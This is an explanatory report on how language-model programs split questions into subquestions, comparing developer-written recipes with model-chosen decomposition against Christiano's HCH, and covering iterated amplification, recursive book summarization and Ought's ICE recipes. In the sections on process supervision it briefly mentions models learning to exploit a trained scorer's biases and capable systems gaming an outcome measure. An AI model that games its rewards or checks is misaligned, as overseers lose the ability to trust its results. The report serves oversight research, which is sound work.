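# Developer-Written Decomposition and Model-Chosen Decomposition in Language-Model Programs

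## Who decides how a question is split

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a reply. Many systems built on language models split the user's question into smaller ones, put each to the model separately and combine the replies into an answer. A *decomposition* is a way of splitting a task into subtasks and combining their answers. In a *fixed program*, a developer wrote the decomposition before the run, while in a system with *model-chosen decomposition*, the language model chooses how to split the task during the run, after receiving it.

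The difference matters to AI safety researchers who hope to keep capable systems under human oversight by having them reason in steps people can follow and check. Their reference point is HCH ("Humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary tree of humans who answer questions by asking one another subquestions. Both kinds of system partly resemble HCH.

### A single call and its limits

The basic unit is the call, which *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) defines as one invocation of a model to produce output. Input and output text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with about 1.33 tokens per English word. The input may hold instructions, the question, documents, earlier replies and results from other software. The model also draws on its training, but it has no access to text from other calls unless a program copies that text into the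 input.

The *context window* limits how much text one call can handle. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's recent models, enough to fit *War and Peace* at roughly 753,000. Some inputs are much larger. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested systems on questions about collections of 1,000 documents, totaling six to eleven million tokens. The model they used, OpenAI's GPT-5, had a window of 272,000 tokens.

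Models use text less accurately as it gets longer, and their accuracy can collapse long before the context window is full. Engineers call this effect context rot, and how soon it starts depends on the task. Frontier models can reliably find a single planted phrase in a million tokens. But when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list, it scored 0.1 out of 100 on inputs of 32,000 tokens.

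Long calls are expensive too. Belcak and colleagues measured three models with downloadable weights and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. They then had two strong commercial models write a summary whenever the text reached a threshold and start afresh from it. Accuracy on tasks with many steps stayed within six percentage points of the ordinary method, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Summaries lose detail, which must cause failures in some tasks, such as when an agent tosses coins all day and then has to report one particular toss. Their remedy is to keep the full record in a file that the model can search.

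Errors also build up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time and a task of 1,000 steps almost never. Small steps make this easier to manage. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) states informally that each step must be small enough that the model is likely to produce the right answer, and no wrong answer is more likely. A program can then ask several times and take the majority answer. *LEAD* (2026) compared this kind of splitting with restarting from a summary, on puzzles whose difficulty lies in their length, and found that isolating the steps accounted for most of the benefit. This fits slightly poorly with the good results from summaries above, but the tasks differ. Fixing a bug in a software project gives the model chances to notice a mistake and go back,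 which a long chain of puzzle moves may not.

### What a decomposition contains

Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would do them any good. The research organisation Ought, which built the literature-search tool Elicit, used this question as an illustration in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). A shortened version of its procedure has three subquestions:

- Which studies tested iron supplements in people like the asker?
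- Which of those studies are reliable enough to count?
- What did the reliable ones find?

Besides the list of questions, a decomposition needs a rule for combining the answers. The rule includes what to do if no study passes the second question (Ought's approach is to loosen the original question and search again). The order of the questions also matters, because the studies must be found before anyone can judge them.

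Another person might have split the same question into benefits, risks and cost. Three people could work on those parts at once, but the split wouldn't require any of them to check whether a study was any good. So the choice of split affects which mistakes people look for.

Subquestions can have subquestions of their own, so the questions form a tree. Each *node* is a point where one question arrives, may be split, and is answered. A *sub-call* is a program's call to a language model to answer part of a larger task, and a *leaf* is a sub-call that answers without splitting further. *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), a tutorial from Ought, uses the term *factored cognition* for breaking reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks, and calls a program that describes how to break down a task a *recipe*.

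### HCH

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in January 2016. In his definition, a human named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to consult. When Hugh receives a question, he may ask the machine subquestions and read its answers before replying. Each of those answers is what a copy of Hugh would have said after consulting further copies, and so on.

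In symbols, write H(*Q*, *M*) for the answer that the human gives to question *Q* with machine *M* available. HCH is then the machine that satisfies

HCH(*Q*) = H(*Q*, HCH).

The equation doesn't specify the shape of the tree. Each human reads a question and decides whether and how to split it. One may answer a simple question directly, while another asks a single subquestion and thinks about the reply before deciding what to ask next.

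Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, while granting that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, because its definition sets no limit on depth, and a tree in which every human asks three subquestions already has 59,049 leaves at ten levels deep. Christiano therefore also described versions that replace the perfect imitation with a real prediction algorithm, so that each node holds the algorithm's guess at what a human would say after consulting other such guesses. Christiano left open whether these versions would be as capable as the algorithm inside them, and whether they would continue to reflect the human's judgement.

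*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, a way to train a model towards this ideal. A human answers questions by putting subquestions to copies of the current model, and the model learns to produce the resulting answers directly. Copies of the improved model then answer the human's subquestions in further training. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an "exponentially large team of copies" of the human, although it may reach its answers by a quite different method from the splitting used in training.

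### Judging steps and judging results

HCH has no answer key, so its answer deserves trust only if each human in the tree handled their own question sensibly. Applying the same idea to machine learning leads to *process supervision*, which means checking or rewarding the steps of reasoning rather than only the final result.

Training on outcomes gives a whole attempt a single score, usually based on whether the final answer is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) compares this with process rewards, which score each step given the question and the steps before it. Outcome scores are reliable and hard to cheat when the checker is trustworthy, but they don't directly show which steps helped. Process rewards give the model more to learn from, but the scorer is itself a trained model, with biases that the model in training can learn to exploit.

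A model's answers can improve while its reasoning gets worse. In the chess experiments of *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), training on outcomes alone improved the model's moves, but increased the error in its estimates of winning chances by up to 112% and cut the internal consistency of its reasoning by up to 69%. Adding rewards for correct intermediate claims preserved the quality of both the moves and the reasoning. A program can verify those claims in chess, but few questions about medicine or public policy allow such checks.

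How much this matters depends on what people want from the system. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback in most other cases. Ought was interested in those other cases. For example, people would have to wait thirty years to train a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts. Even where people have a measure of success, Ought argued, it will eventually be easier for a sufficiently capable system to game the measure than to do the job.

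Without results, a person must judge whether the work is structured correctly. Ought compared this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules. Such a plan needs parts that make sense on their own, so Ought called breaking long tasks into short ones of this kind the fundamental problem of process-based systems. People can then demonstrate the short tasks or give feedback on them, even when the whole task is beyond them. Process supervision in Ought's programme therefore came to depend on decompositions that humans can understand.

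Ought conceded that the approach gives up some performance, because training all the parts together for the best final score will almost always improve that score. Such training also erodes the separate meaning of the parts. Ought therefore called outcome-based optimisation an attractor, and pointed to computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones.

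### Who decides, and when

A decomposition that people can understand does not have to be written by a person. Ought noted in passing that the system's designer can split the task, or the system can do so on the fly, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all."

A year later, *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) made this one dimension of a taxonomy of reasoning processes. The *designer* is whoever decides how to compose the reasoning steps. It can be the developer, the end user, the language model, or a mixture, as when a developer supplies a set of possible splits and the model picks among them. Developers designed the paper's own programs, and the model occasionally made choices within them.

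The taxonomy classifies who designed the decomposition separately from what the steps do, what the decomposition is for, and whether the steps cause the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may not have used that reasoning. But if a program passes the reasoning to a second call, and gives that call nothing else from which to solve the task, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer, no matter who designed the decomposition.

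Methods differ in when the decomposition is decided as well as in who decides it. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys 77 papers, tools and benchmarks, and sorts methods by when the structure of the work is settled: before deployment, after the task arrives but before any step runs, or while the steps are running. It counts a program with loops and branches as static if someone wrote them in beforehand. For example, a program that applies the same question to every paragraph might make 30 calls for one paper and 300 for another, but it uses the same decomposition for both.

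Systems such as FlowReasoner are hard to classify because a trained controller writes a new workflow for each query, and the workflow then runs as written. Yue and colleagues class these systems as dynamic. This report can do the same if it counts a run as beginning when the task arrives. A plan that the model writes for one particular question is then a model-chosen decomposition, even if the model never revises it.

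Models can also design programs in advance. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a model proposes whole programs, tests them on sample tasks, keeps an archive of the good ones and builds on those. AFlow similarly searches over arrangements of ready-made operations. Developers choose the search space and the scoring method, but the search determines the split, which stays fixed once the program is in use.

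Putting the two questions together, and leaving mixtures aside, gives four combinations.

| | Before the task arrives | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| **A human decides** | Fixed program (ICE recipes, DSPy pipelines) | HCH |
| **A model decides** | Automated workflow search (ADAS, AFlow) | Recursive Language Models |

Ought's Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) is a tool for running and inspecting hand-written recipes. In DSPy, a developer lays out the modules of a pipeline, and software tunes the prompts inside them. A Recursive Language Model writes code that splits its input and calls models on the pieces.

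HCH belongs to a category that neither practical kind of system fits, because a person decides how to split each question. A fixed program does not join this category just because people answer its questions. Stuhlmüller and colleagues describe a mode in which a person, instead of the model, types the answer to every question in a recipe, but the recipe still determines the questions. An end user who splits a question by hand, reads the replies and asks again does belong in HCH's category.

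This is why the comparison with HCH is hard. A human writes a fixed program, just as a human chooses the split at every node of HCH, but the programmer never saw the question. A Recursive Language Model chooses its split with the question available, as Hugh would, but it isn't human. Which is closer to HCH depends on how much human authorship matters relative to being able to respond to the particular question, and the definition of HCH includes no such weighting.

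## Early amplification experiments with scripted splitting

In HCH, a person reads each question and decides how to split it. The first machine-learning experiments on amplification used scripted splitting instead. In 2018, OpenAI researchers split questions with hand-written algorithms. In 2021, another OpenAI team had people help train a model to summarise books, but still divided each book using a fixed procedure.

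### Training an agent on its own assisted answers

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a model on questions that nobody can answer or mark directly, but that a person can break into easier ones. Their method has an expert, *H*, who splits questions and combines the answers, and an agent, *X*, which is the model in training. Another model, *H′*, learns to imitate the expert. Four processes run in parallel:

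1. *H* receives a question and poses a subquestion, which *X* answers. After a fixed number of such rounds, *H* gives a final answer. The program stores the whole exchange.
2. *H′* trains on the stored exchanges, learning to predict the subquestions and final answers that *H* would give.
3. *H′* stands in for *H* on many more questions, again with *X* answering the subquestions. The program records each question with its final answer.
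4. *X* trains on these pairs, learning to get from the question to the final answer without any splitting.

At first *X* answers at random, so the only good answers are to questions that *H* can handle alone. *X* learns to copy those answers. *H* can then use *X*'s help to answer slightly harder questions, and *X* learns to answer those too.

*H′* is meant to save the expert's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which the researchers expected to take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. Its training has to continue throughout, because the replies it works with change as *X* changes.

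The loop contains no answer key for the main questions. The standard for a good answer depends on how the expert splits the question and combines the replies. In the paper's example, a person choosing between two designs for a public transit system might split the question into usefulness, cost and possible risks. Someone then has to decide how much extra cost a more useful system is worth. Christiano and colleagues hoped that *X* would learn value judgements like this one along with the technical work.

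### A script in place of the expert

The experiments used five puzzles with definite answers rather than judgements of this kind. One puzzle was to find the distance between two points in a network, and another was to work out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables. For each puzzle, the researchers wrote an algorithm to play the part of *H*. They explained in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), that a real person would have introduced complications and that they planned to use one later.

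One of the puzzles is about repeated shuffling. A permutation σ is a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items, and σᵏ(*x*) is the position that an item starting at *x* reaches after *k* shuffles. The agent has to answer for any *k* from 2 to 63. The script can look up the effect of a single shuffle, and it splits longer questions by the rule

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))).

Suppose the question is where an item at position 5 ends up after 13 shuffles. Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, the script first queries *X* for the item's position after six shuffles. If *X* returns 40, the script queries *X* for where an item at position 40 ends up after six more. If *X* returns 22, the script looks up one further shuffle from 22 and returns the result. The subquestion about position 40 depends on an earlier reply, as a person's follow-up question might in HCH. But the script produces it with a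 two-line rule that handles every question in the puzzle.

Two or three shuffles need only lookups, so *X* has correct answers to learn from at the start. Once it has learned them, the script can use *X* to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Errors carry over from one level to the next. If *X* is right about six shuffles 95% of the time, the assisted answer for 13 will be right only about 90% of the time, though this accuracy rises as *X* improves. Without a trained agent, the splitting would save no work, because 13 shuffles would take 13 lookups.

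*X* learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while *H′* learned to split from 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the script, depending on the puzzle. This is some evidence that copying an expert's splits can take far fewer examples than copying their answers, but these splits were about as easy to copy as splits can be. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. They also said that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits that people would produce.

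They did argue that a split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the agent working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, the agent has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, and they have no conflicting interests, unlike the members of a human team.

*H′* had learned to reproduce a developer's rule, even though it chose subquestions after seeing the question, which would normally make its split model-chosen. If a person had taken the role of *H*, the same training would have produced a model that imitates how people decompose questions. Such a model differs from one trained to find whatever split gives the best final score, because it learns from examples of what a person would have asked.

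### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) uses a task that people can do, but only slowly. The labellers, paid workers who supplied the training data, took over twelve hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it. The model, GPT-3, could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for a whole novel.

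If a text was short enough, the model summarised it. If not, a program cut it into pieces of similar length, had the model summarise each piece, joined the summaries and had the model summarise the result. The program cut an average book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each. At the next level, the model combined 10 to 13 passage summaries at a time, leaving about 20 longer summaries, and two further rounds usually produced a summary of the whole book. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so that it had some idea of the story so far.

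Wu and colleagues described a more general system in which a model learns both to *decompose*, by asking for the answer to a simpler task, and to *respond*, by answering with any replies it has received. Their own model learned only to respond. Ordinary code did the decomposing, based on little besides the length of the text. It tended to cut at breaks such as blank lines, but the exact places were partly random, and moving them changed the final summaries significantly.

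Labellers gave feedback on individual summaries. They first wrote summaries of passages, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for further training. The team repeated this higher up the tree, where the model summarised sets of its own summaries. Each summary received its own reward, and no reward passed between nodes, so this was process supervision with people judging the steps.

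Labellers needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage, then four minutes to write a summary or one and a half to compare two summaries. With whole books, each example would have taken over 50 times as long. At higher levels, labellers worked from the summaries produced at the level below instead of the book. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) lists this as an advantage of the method.

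They could do this because the split was known in advance and uniform. Every node held the same kind of task, so one set of instructions, to include what matters and be accurate and clear, covered the whole tree. Each summary also covered a definite stretch of text, so the labeller knew exactly what to compare it with. Someone who doubted an isolated fact in the final summary could trace it down the tree to a passage in the book. If the split had varied from book to book, labellers would also have had to judge whether each split was sensible.

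Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge a summary only against the text that the model had received. If the model misread a passage in one summary and faithfully repeated the mistake in the next, the labeller checking the second summary would have no reason to object. The researchers would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text, with the lower summaries as an aid, but the model's short context window prevented this. Poor summaries also made the judgments less reliable, since labellers agreed with one another less when the text they were given was less coherent.

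### How good the summaries were

Scoring whole-book summaries still required people who had read the books. The team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all too recent to have been in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for human-written ones, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones.

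Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, as one would expect if errors accumulate from step to step. Training on the whole tree didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first set of passages in each tree and the summary that combined them did about as well.

Some of the failures came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. In a mystery novel, the summary of an early passage may omit a detail that seems trivial until a revelation hundreds of pages later. Wu and colleagues also described love or resentment that builds through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a major theme of the book.

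Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, later gave a formula that separates this loss from others. They express the score of a split system, as a fraction of the ideal score, as a product:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(combining) × ρ(model).

Here ρ(task) is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every piece had the best possible answer and the answers were combined as well as possible. The other two factors measure losses from imperfect combining and from mistakes on the pieces. If ρ(task) is low, better models can't recover the lost score, because splitting has already lost the information. In experiments on texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting helped with summarising and question answering. It did badly at naming a masked speaker in a long dialogue, which depends on clues spread across the whole text.

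Wu and colleagues thought that a learned splitting procedure might ease some of these problems, but not all. It could divide a book at better places or generate a question about a suspicious detail, but it might still miss a theme that is barely visible in any one chapter. They left open whether a model could learn to decompose hard real-world tasks and which tasks are suitable for decomposition.

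One small test suggests that some of the loss came from what the model was asked at each node, rather than from where the program cut the text. The researchers ran the usual tree on 100 questions about books and film scripts, adding the question at every step. The final summaries clearly answered 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But each new question required another run through the whole text.

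### Later work

Researchers still use the book-summarization procedure, now called hierarchical merging, as a baseline for newer methods, although the limits that made it necessary are gone. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) notes that even the best models still produced unfaithful summaries this way, and gets better summaries by supplying relevant source text at each merge. Wu and colleagues had wanted to give their labellers similar text.

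Many models can now read a whole novel in one call, so the book no longer has to be split, but their summaries still cover it unevenly. In 2021, the labellers complained that the model focused too much on the early parts of books. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recent models' summaries of 150 novels with Wikipedia's and found that the models put too much weight on the endings. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually wrote fuller summaries of 25 classics with the text than from memory. But for a few books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, some of the summaries from memory were fuller.

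Researchers have also trained models to do the splitting. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) used records of people repairing programs to train a model to break programs into pieces that people could repair quickly. The training rewards splits that help the human supervisor, whether or not a person would have split the program that way.

Model-made splits don't always help the person checking. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini divide safety-related judgements into subtasks, fill in the answers it was confident about and leave the rest to human raters. The raters' overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone. The pre-filled answers may explain the drop better than the splitting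 does. On one of the eight datasets, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

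## Ought's Interactive Composition Explorer and its hand-written recipes

The book-summarising program split every text by length, regardless of subject. Ought wanted recipes suited to the question, such as how to judge a clinical trial. In October 2022 it released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), the Python library it used to write recipes, which includes a viewer for inspecting their runs. Ought published ICE with the *Factored Cognition Primer*, hoping that other people would work on recipes too.

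### Recipes and traces

Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (2022), the documentation for the software, defines a recipe as steps that would produce a good overall answer if a human did each one well in isolation. Developers can plan around what current models do well, but the recipe doesn't specify who or what performs the steps. A separate component, called an agent, performs each step and keeps no memory between steps. The same recipe can therefore run with a model, a person, or a person correcting the model's suggestions.

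A wrong answer can come from a badly done step or from the recipe itself. To find out which, a developer needs a *trace*, the record of every call in a run, with its inputs and outputs. ICE shows the trace as a tree of calls. It also provides a table that the developer can sort and filter, which helps when the same function has run hundreds of times. Selecting a call shows its source code, the reply and the exact prompt, with colours marking the parts of the prompt that the program filled in.

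Reppert and colleagues built a way of working around these traces, which they called *iterated decomposition*:

1. Start with a minimal split, such as finding the most relevant passage in a paper and then answering from it.
2. Run it on cases with known answers.
3. Score the results, by hand or with a model.
4. Look through the traces of the failures to find the step that went wrong.
5. Improve that step by splitting it further, giving the model more context or rewording the prompt, then go back to step 2.

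The developer usually changes only the program and leaves the model as it was. This kind of process supervision fixes the recipe rather than training a model.

The workflow also needs known answers, although Ought had argued for process supervision mainly because many important questions have none. Reppert and colleagues had to create the answers for two of their three case studies. Two hired workers each wrote an answer, and someone from Ought settled on a final version, usually after substantial changes. The studies therefore test whether a developer with known answers can use traces to improve a recipe, but not whether people could build a good recipe without an answer key.

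### The placebo recipe

A placebo is a dummy treatment that researchers give to a control group so that participants can't tell whether they are getting the real one. Readers of a medical trial want to know whether it used a placebo, and what the placebo was, because this affects how much they can trust the result. Reppert and colleagues called the first question classification and the second description. They chose the task partly because it was fairly easy. Nearly all papers that used a placebo said so explicitly.

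The baseline was Elicit's existing two-step method for answering questions about papers. A small model called monoT5 ranked the paragraphs by relevance to the question. The program then gave the top paragraph to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with instructions to answer from that excerpt or reply that the excerpt didn't mention the answer. On a held-out test set, the baseline classified 71% of 48 trials correctly and gave a correct description for 25% of the 20 trials that had a placebo.

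The baseline misclassified 14 trials, all of which had used a placebo. Each time, the ranking missed the clearest evidence of this in the paper. In ten cases, the top paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, it mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the model classified the trial as having none. In a vitamin C trial, for example, the top paragraph compared outcomes in the vitamin C and placebo groups, but the description of the placebo, dextrose in water, was elsewhere in the paper.

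The new recipe had two branches, which approached the question separately. One looked at the trial's *arms*, the groups that received different treatments, because papers usually describe these clearly. The other checked every paragraph, because evidence about placebos is often scattered and sometimes contradictory. Reppert and colleagues give a simplified run on a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania. The trial-arms branch went as follows:

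1. The model compared pairs of paragraphs to find the ones that best identified the arms. From these it answered that the arms were azithromycin and placebo.
2. It found the paragraphs relevant to each arm and described them. The placebo group had received the liquid used to carry the drug, in an identical bottle.
3. It judged that one of the arms looked like a placebo.
4. It judged that participants could tell which arm they were in.
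5. Because of that last judgement, a rule in the program changed the branch's answer from "yes" to "unclear".

In the paragraph branch, the model reasoned step by step about each paragraph separately and decided whether it indicated a placebo. A rule then combined the replies, returning "yes" if at least one paragraph indicated a placebo and none indicated that there wasn't one, and "no" otherwise. For the azithromycin trial, the branch returned "yes". A final rule accepted a "yes" from either branch if the other didn't contradict it, so the recipe reached the right answer.

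It did so despite a plain mistake in step 4, which answered that participants might be able to tell the treatments apart even though the model had just described the bottles as identical. The traces showed that this mistake was typical. Whenever the trial-arms branch provisionally identified a placebo, it then answered that participants might be able to tell, and gave "unclear" as its final answer. Almost all of the improvement came from the paragraph branch. Without the traces, it would have been easy to credit the trial-arms branch, which looks more like the way an expert reads a trial.

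The new recipe classified 47 of the 48 trials correctly (98%). To describe the placebos, the program ranked the paragraphs again and had the model answer from several of them together, which raised accuracy from 5 of 20 placebos (25%) to 13 of 20 (65%). These two improvements overlap, because the baseline didn't generate a description if it had classified the trial as having no placebo, and this accounts for 14 of its 15 failures. But it would have failed on those 14 anyway, because the paragraphs it had selected didn't contain the description.

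Reppert and colleagues then tried a rule that used no language model. It returned "no placebo" if the paper contained a term such as "open-label", meaning that participants knew what they were getting. Otherwise, it returned "placebo" if the paper contained a word like "placebo", and used the first sentence containing such a word as the description.

| Method | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
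|---|---|---|
| Elicit baseline | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |
| Final recipe | 98% | 65% |

The recipe classified only two more trials correctly than a keyword rule written in a few lines of ordinary code. The keyword rule was much worse at describing placebos, because the first sentence to mention a placebo rarely explains what it was. The evidence for the recipe therefore comes mostly from the descriptions, and from a sample of just 20.

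The 14 errors in the diagnosis exactly match the baseline's errors on the test set. If the researchers studied those errors before writing the new recipe, the test was less independent than it appears, although they also describe reading papers from a separate validation set. The single-prompt method was also limited to 4,096 tokens, including the reply. Current models can read a whole paper in one call, so the method's 30% on descriptions is weak evidence about whether a recipe like this would still help.

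### Adherence and questions about NLP papers

The second case study involved harder questions about trials. The program had to name each trial in a paper, name its arms, and report adherence, meaning how well the participants in each arm had kept to the treatment. Describing adherence often takes a sentence or two, and papers discuss it in so many ways that a keyword rule wouldn't work well. The papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms in the test set.

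The baseline scored 53% on adherence, while a program that answered "not mentioned" every time would have scored about 59%. Most of the baseline's errors were reports that a paper didn't mention adherence when it did, and in all 51 of these cases the program had selected the wrong paragraph. When Reppert and colleagues supplied the right paragraphs by hand, the same answering step scored 77%, so they worked on selection first.

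Their new method made use of a sentence from the baseline's prompt: "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". For each paragraph, the program measured how likely the model was to reply with that sentence. If the sentence has *t* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the score is

exp[(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | the prompt and the tokens before *x*ᵢ)],

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens. A low score means that the model would be surprised to see the sentence, so the paragraph probably does contain an answer. The program kept every paragraph that passed a threshold instead of only the best one. On adherence, the share of relevant paragraphs that it found rose from 9% to 76%.

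The researchers tested other steps too. In *pruning*, the model looked at all the selected paragraphs together and dropped the ones it didn't need. Another step added context in square brackets, for instance to explain what "it" referred to. They also put worked examples in the prompt, each with an excerpt and an expert's answer. They tried some of these methods on QASPER, a collection of questions about papers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. They sampled 100 questions, leaving out any that required a table or figure.

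| Method | Trials | Arms | Adherence | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit baseline | 40% | 55% | 53% | 38% |
| New selection | 55% | 78% | 61% | 55% |
| New selection and pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% | 53% |
| New selection and added context | 65% | 75% | 54% | not tested |
| New selection and worked examples | 70% | 86% | 70% | 69% |

Pruning helped a little with naming trials and hurt everything else. It removed irrelevant paragraphs, but also too many useful ones. Adding context also helped with naming trials, where a paragraph may not make clear which experiment it describes. But it made the other two answers less accurate than they were with the new selection method alone. Most paragraphs about adherence already made sense by themselves, and the extra text was a distraction.

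Worked examples helped on every task, mainly by showing the model what a complete answer looked like. For one trial of food supplements, the model had reported only that compliance was good. With examples in the prompt, it also gave the average daily intake, about 400 kcal. The final version still made 40 errors on adherence, compared with 64 for the baseline. It missed less information than the baseline, but more often reported something irrelevant or answered the wrong question.

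The researchers had developed the method on medical trials, so the QASPER result is some evidence that it carries over to other subjects. It is weaker evidence that splitting questions into more parts helps, because the best version had the same two stages as the baseline, selecting passages and answering from them, and improved because each stage worked better. Iterated decomposition allows this kind of improvement, since its last step lets the developer improve a part without splitting it. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that their decompositions were fairly simple, even when they made hundreds of calls.

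### A recipe in which the model writes the subquestions

In the recipes above, the developer wrote every question in advance or, as with QASPER, the user supplied it. The *Factored Cognition Primer* also contains a recipe in which the model writes the subquestions. Stuhlmüller and colleagues call it recursive amplification, after Christiano's work, although it involves no training. The program takes a question and a number called the depth, and works as follows:

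1. If the depth is 0, the model answers the question directly.
2. Otherwise, the program has the model write two to five subquestions that someone could answer without seeing the original question.
3. The program runs this same recipe on every subquestion at once, with the depth reduced by one.
4. It places the subquestions and their answers above the original question as background information, and has the model answer.

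The number of calls grows quickly. Suppose the model always writes *b* subquestions, and let C(*d*) be the number of calls at depth *d*. Then C(0) = 1 and

C(*d*) = 2 + *b* × C(*d* − 1),

where the 2 stands for one call to write the subquestions and one to combine the answers. With five subquestions each time, the recipe makes 7 calls at depth 1, 37 at depth 2 and 187 at depth 3.

The Primer's example is a question about the effect of creatine, a dietary supplement, on cognition. At depth 0, the model answered that creatine improved cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. At depth 1, it answered that some studies had found better memory and reaction times while others had found no significant effect. At depth 2, it described the evidence as inconclusive.

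Stuhlmüller and colleagues didn't check these answers against the research, so the steady progress they seem to show is unconfirmed. Splitting the question may also not have caused the change. One of the five subquestions, "How does creatine affect cognition?", rephrases the original question. The model's reply to it already mentioned memory, reaction times and the mixed results, so the final call could do little more than repeat it. Asking the question twice, with slightly different wording, might have worked just as well.

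In this recipe, the developer fixes the depth, the limits on the number of subquestions, the order of work and how answers go back into the prompt. The model decides what the subquestions are and how to use the answers. ICE can therefore run model-chosen decompositions as well as fixed programs, and this recipe combines the two, as Ought's own taxonomy allows.

Most of the differences from HCH also come from the parts that the developer fixed. Unlike a person in HCH, the model can't choose to answer an easy question immediately, so at depth 2 it has to break even "What is cognition?" into subquestions. It also has to write all its subquestions before it sees any answers. A person who takes the model's place chooses the subquestions, as in HCH, but under the same restrictions.

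The Primer leaves removing these restrictions as an exercise for the reader. One exercise is to have the model ask its subquestions one at a time, so that later ones can depend on earlier replies. Another is to let the model decide whether to answer or ask another question, and to see how deep the recursion goes without a limit. With both changes, the model would control the shape of the tree, much as Hugh does in Christiano's definition.

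In another of the Primer's recipes, the model chooses among three options written by a developer: a web search, a calculation in Python and written reasoning. The program runs whichever gets the highest probability. For a question about the population of Germany, the model gave web search a 99% probability. In the recipe for calculations, the model writes a Python expression and the program executes it, which Stuhlmüller and colleagues warn is dangerous outside experimental code. A chapter on choosing a sequence of actions, each based on the results so far, contains only an introduction, an exercise and a note that the rest is unwritten.

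### What Ought expected and what became of it

Ought did not expect people to keep writing recipes by hand. Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead in early 2023 because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in a single call. They expected this lead to disappear, and wrote that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training "will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

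Reppert and colleagues hoped to prevent this by automating their own workflow. Better tools would first let programmers improve a recipe many times a day. Models would then learn to use the same tools to split tasks and to find and repair failing steps during the run. Training models to imitate complex recipes would make the recipes more efficient to run. They expected machines to do almost all of the decomposition and supervision eventually, but wanted humans to remain able, in principle, to understand how models were solving complex tasks.

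Ought had earlier sketched how a system might keep its parts understandable without constant human effort. One part would propose changes, and another would reject any change that left a component without a clear role of its own, even if results improved. Ought conceded that this would protect only individual systems and that it assumed a fairly sharp line between clear and unclear roles. The people running the system would also have to keep the second part when removing it would raise their scores, and the sketch gives them little reason to do so.

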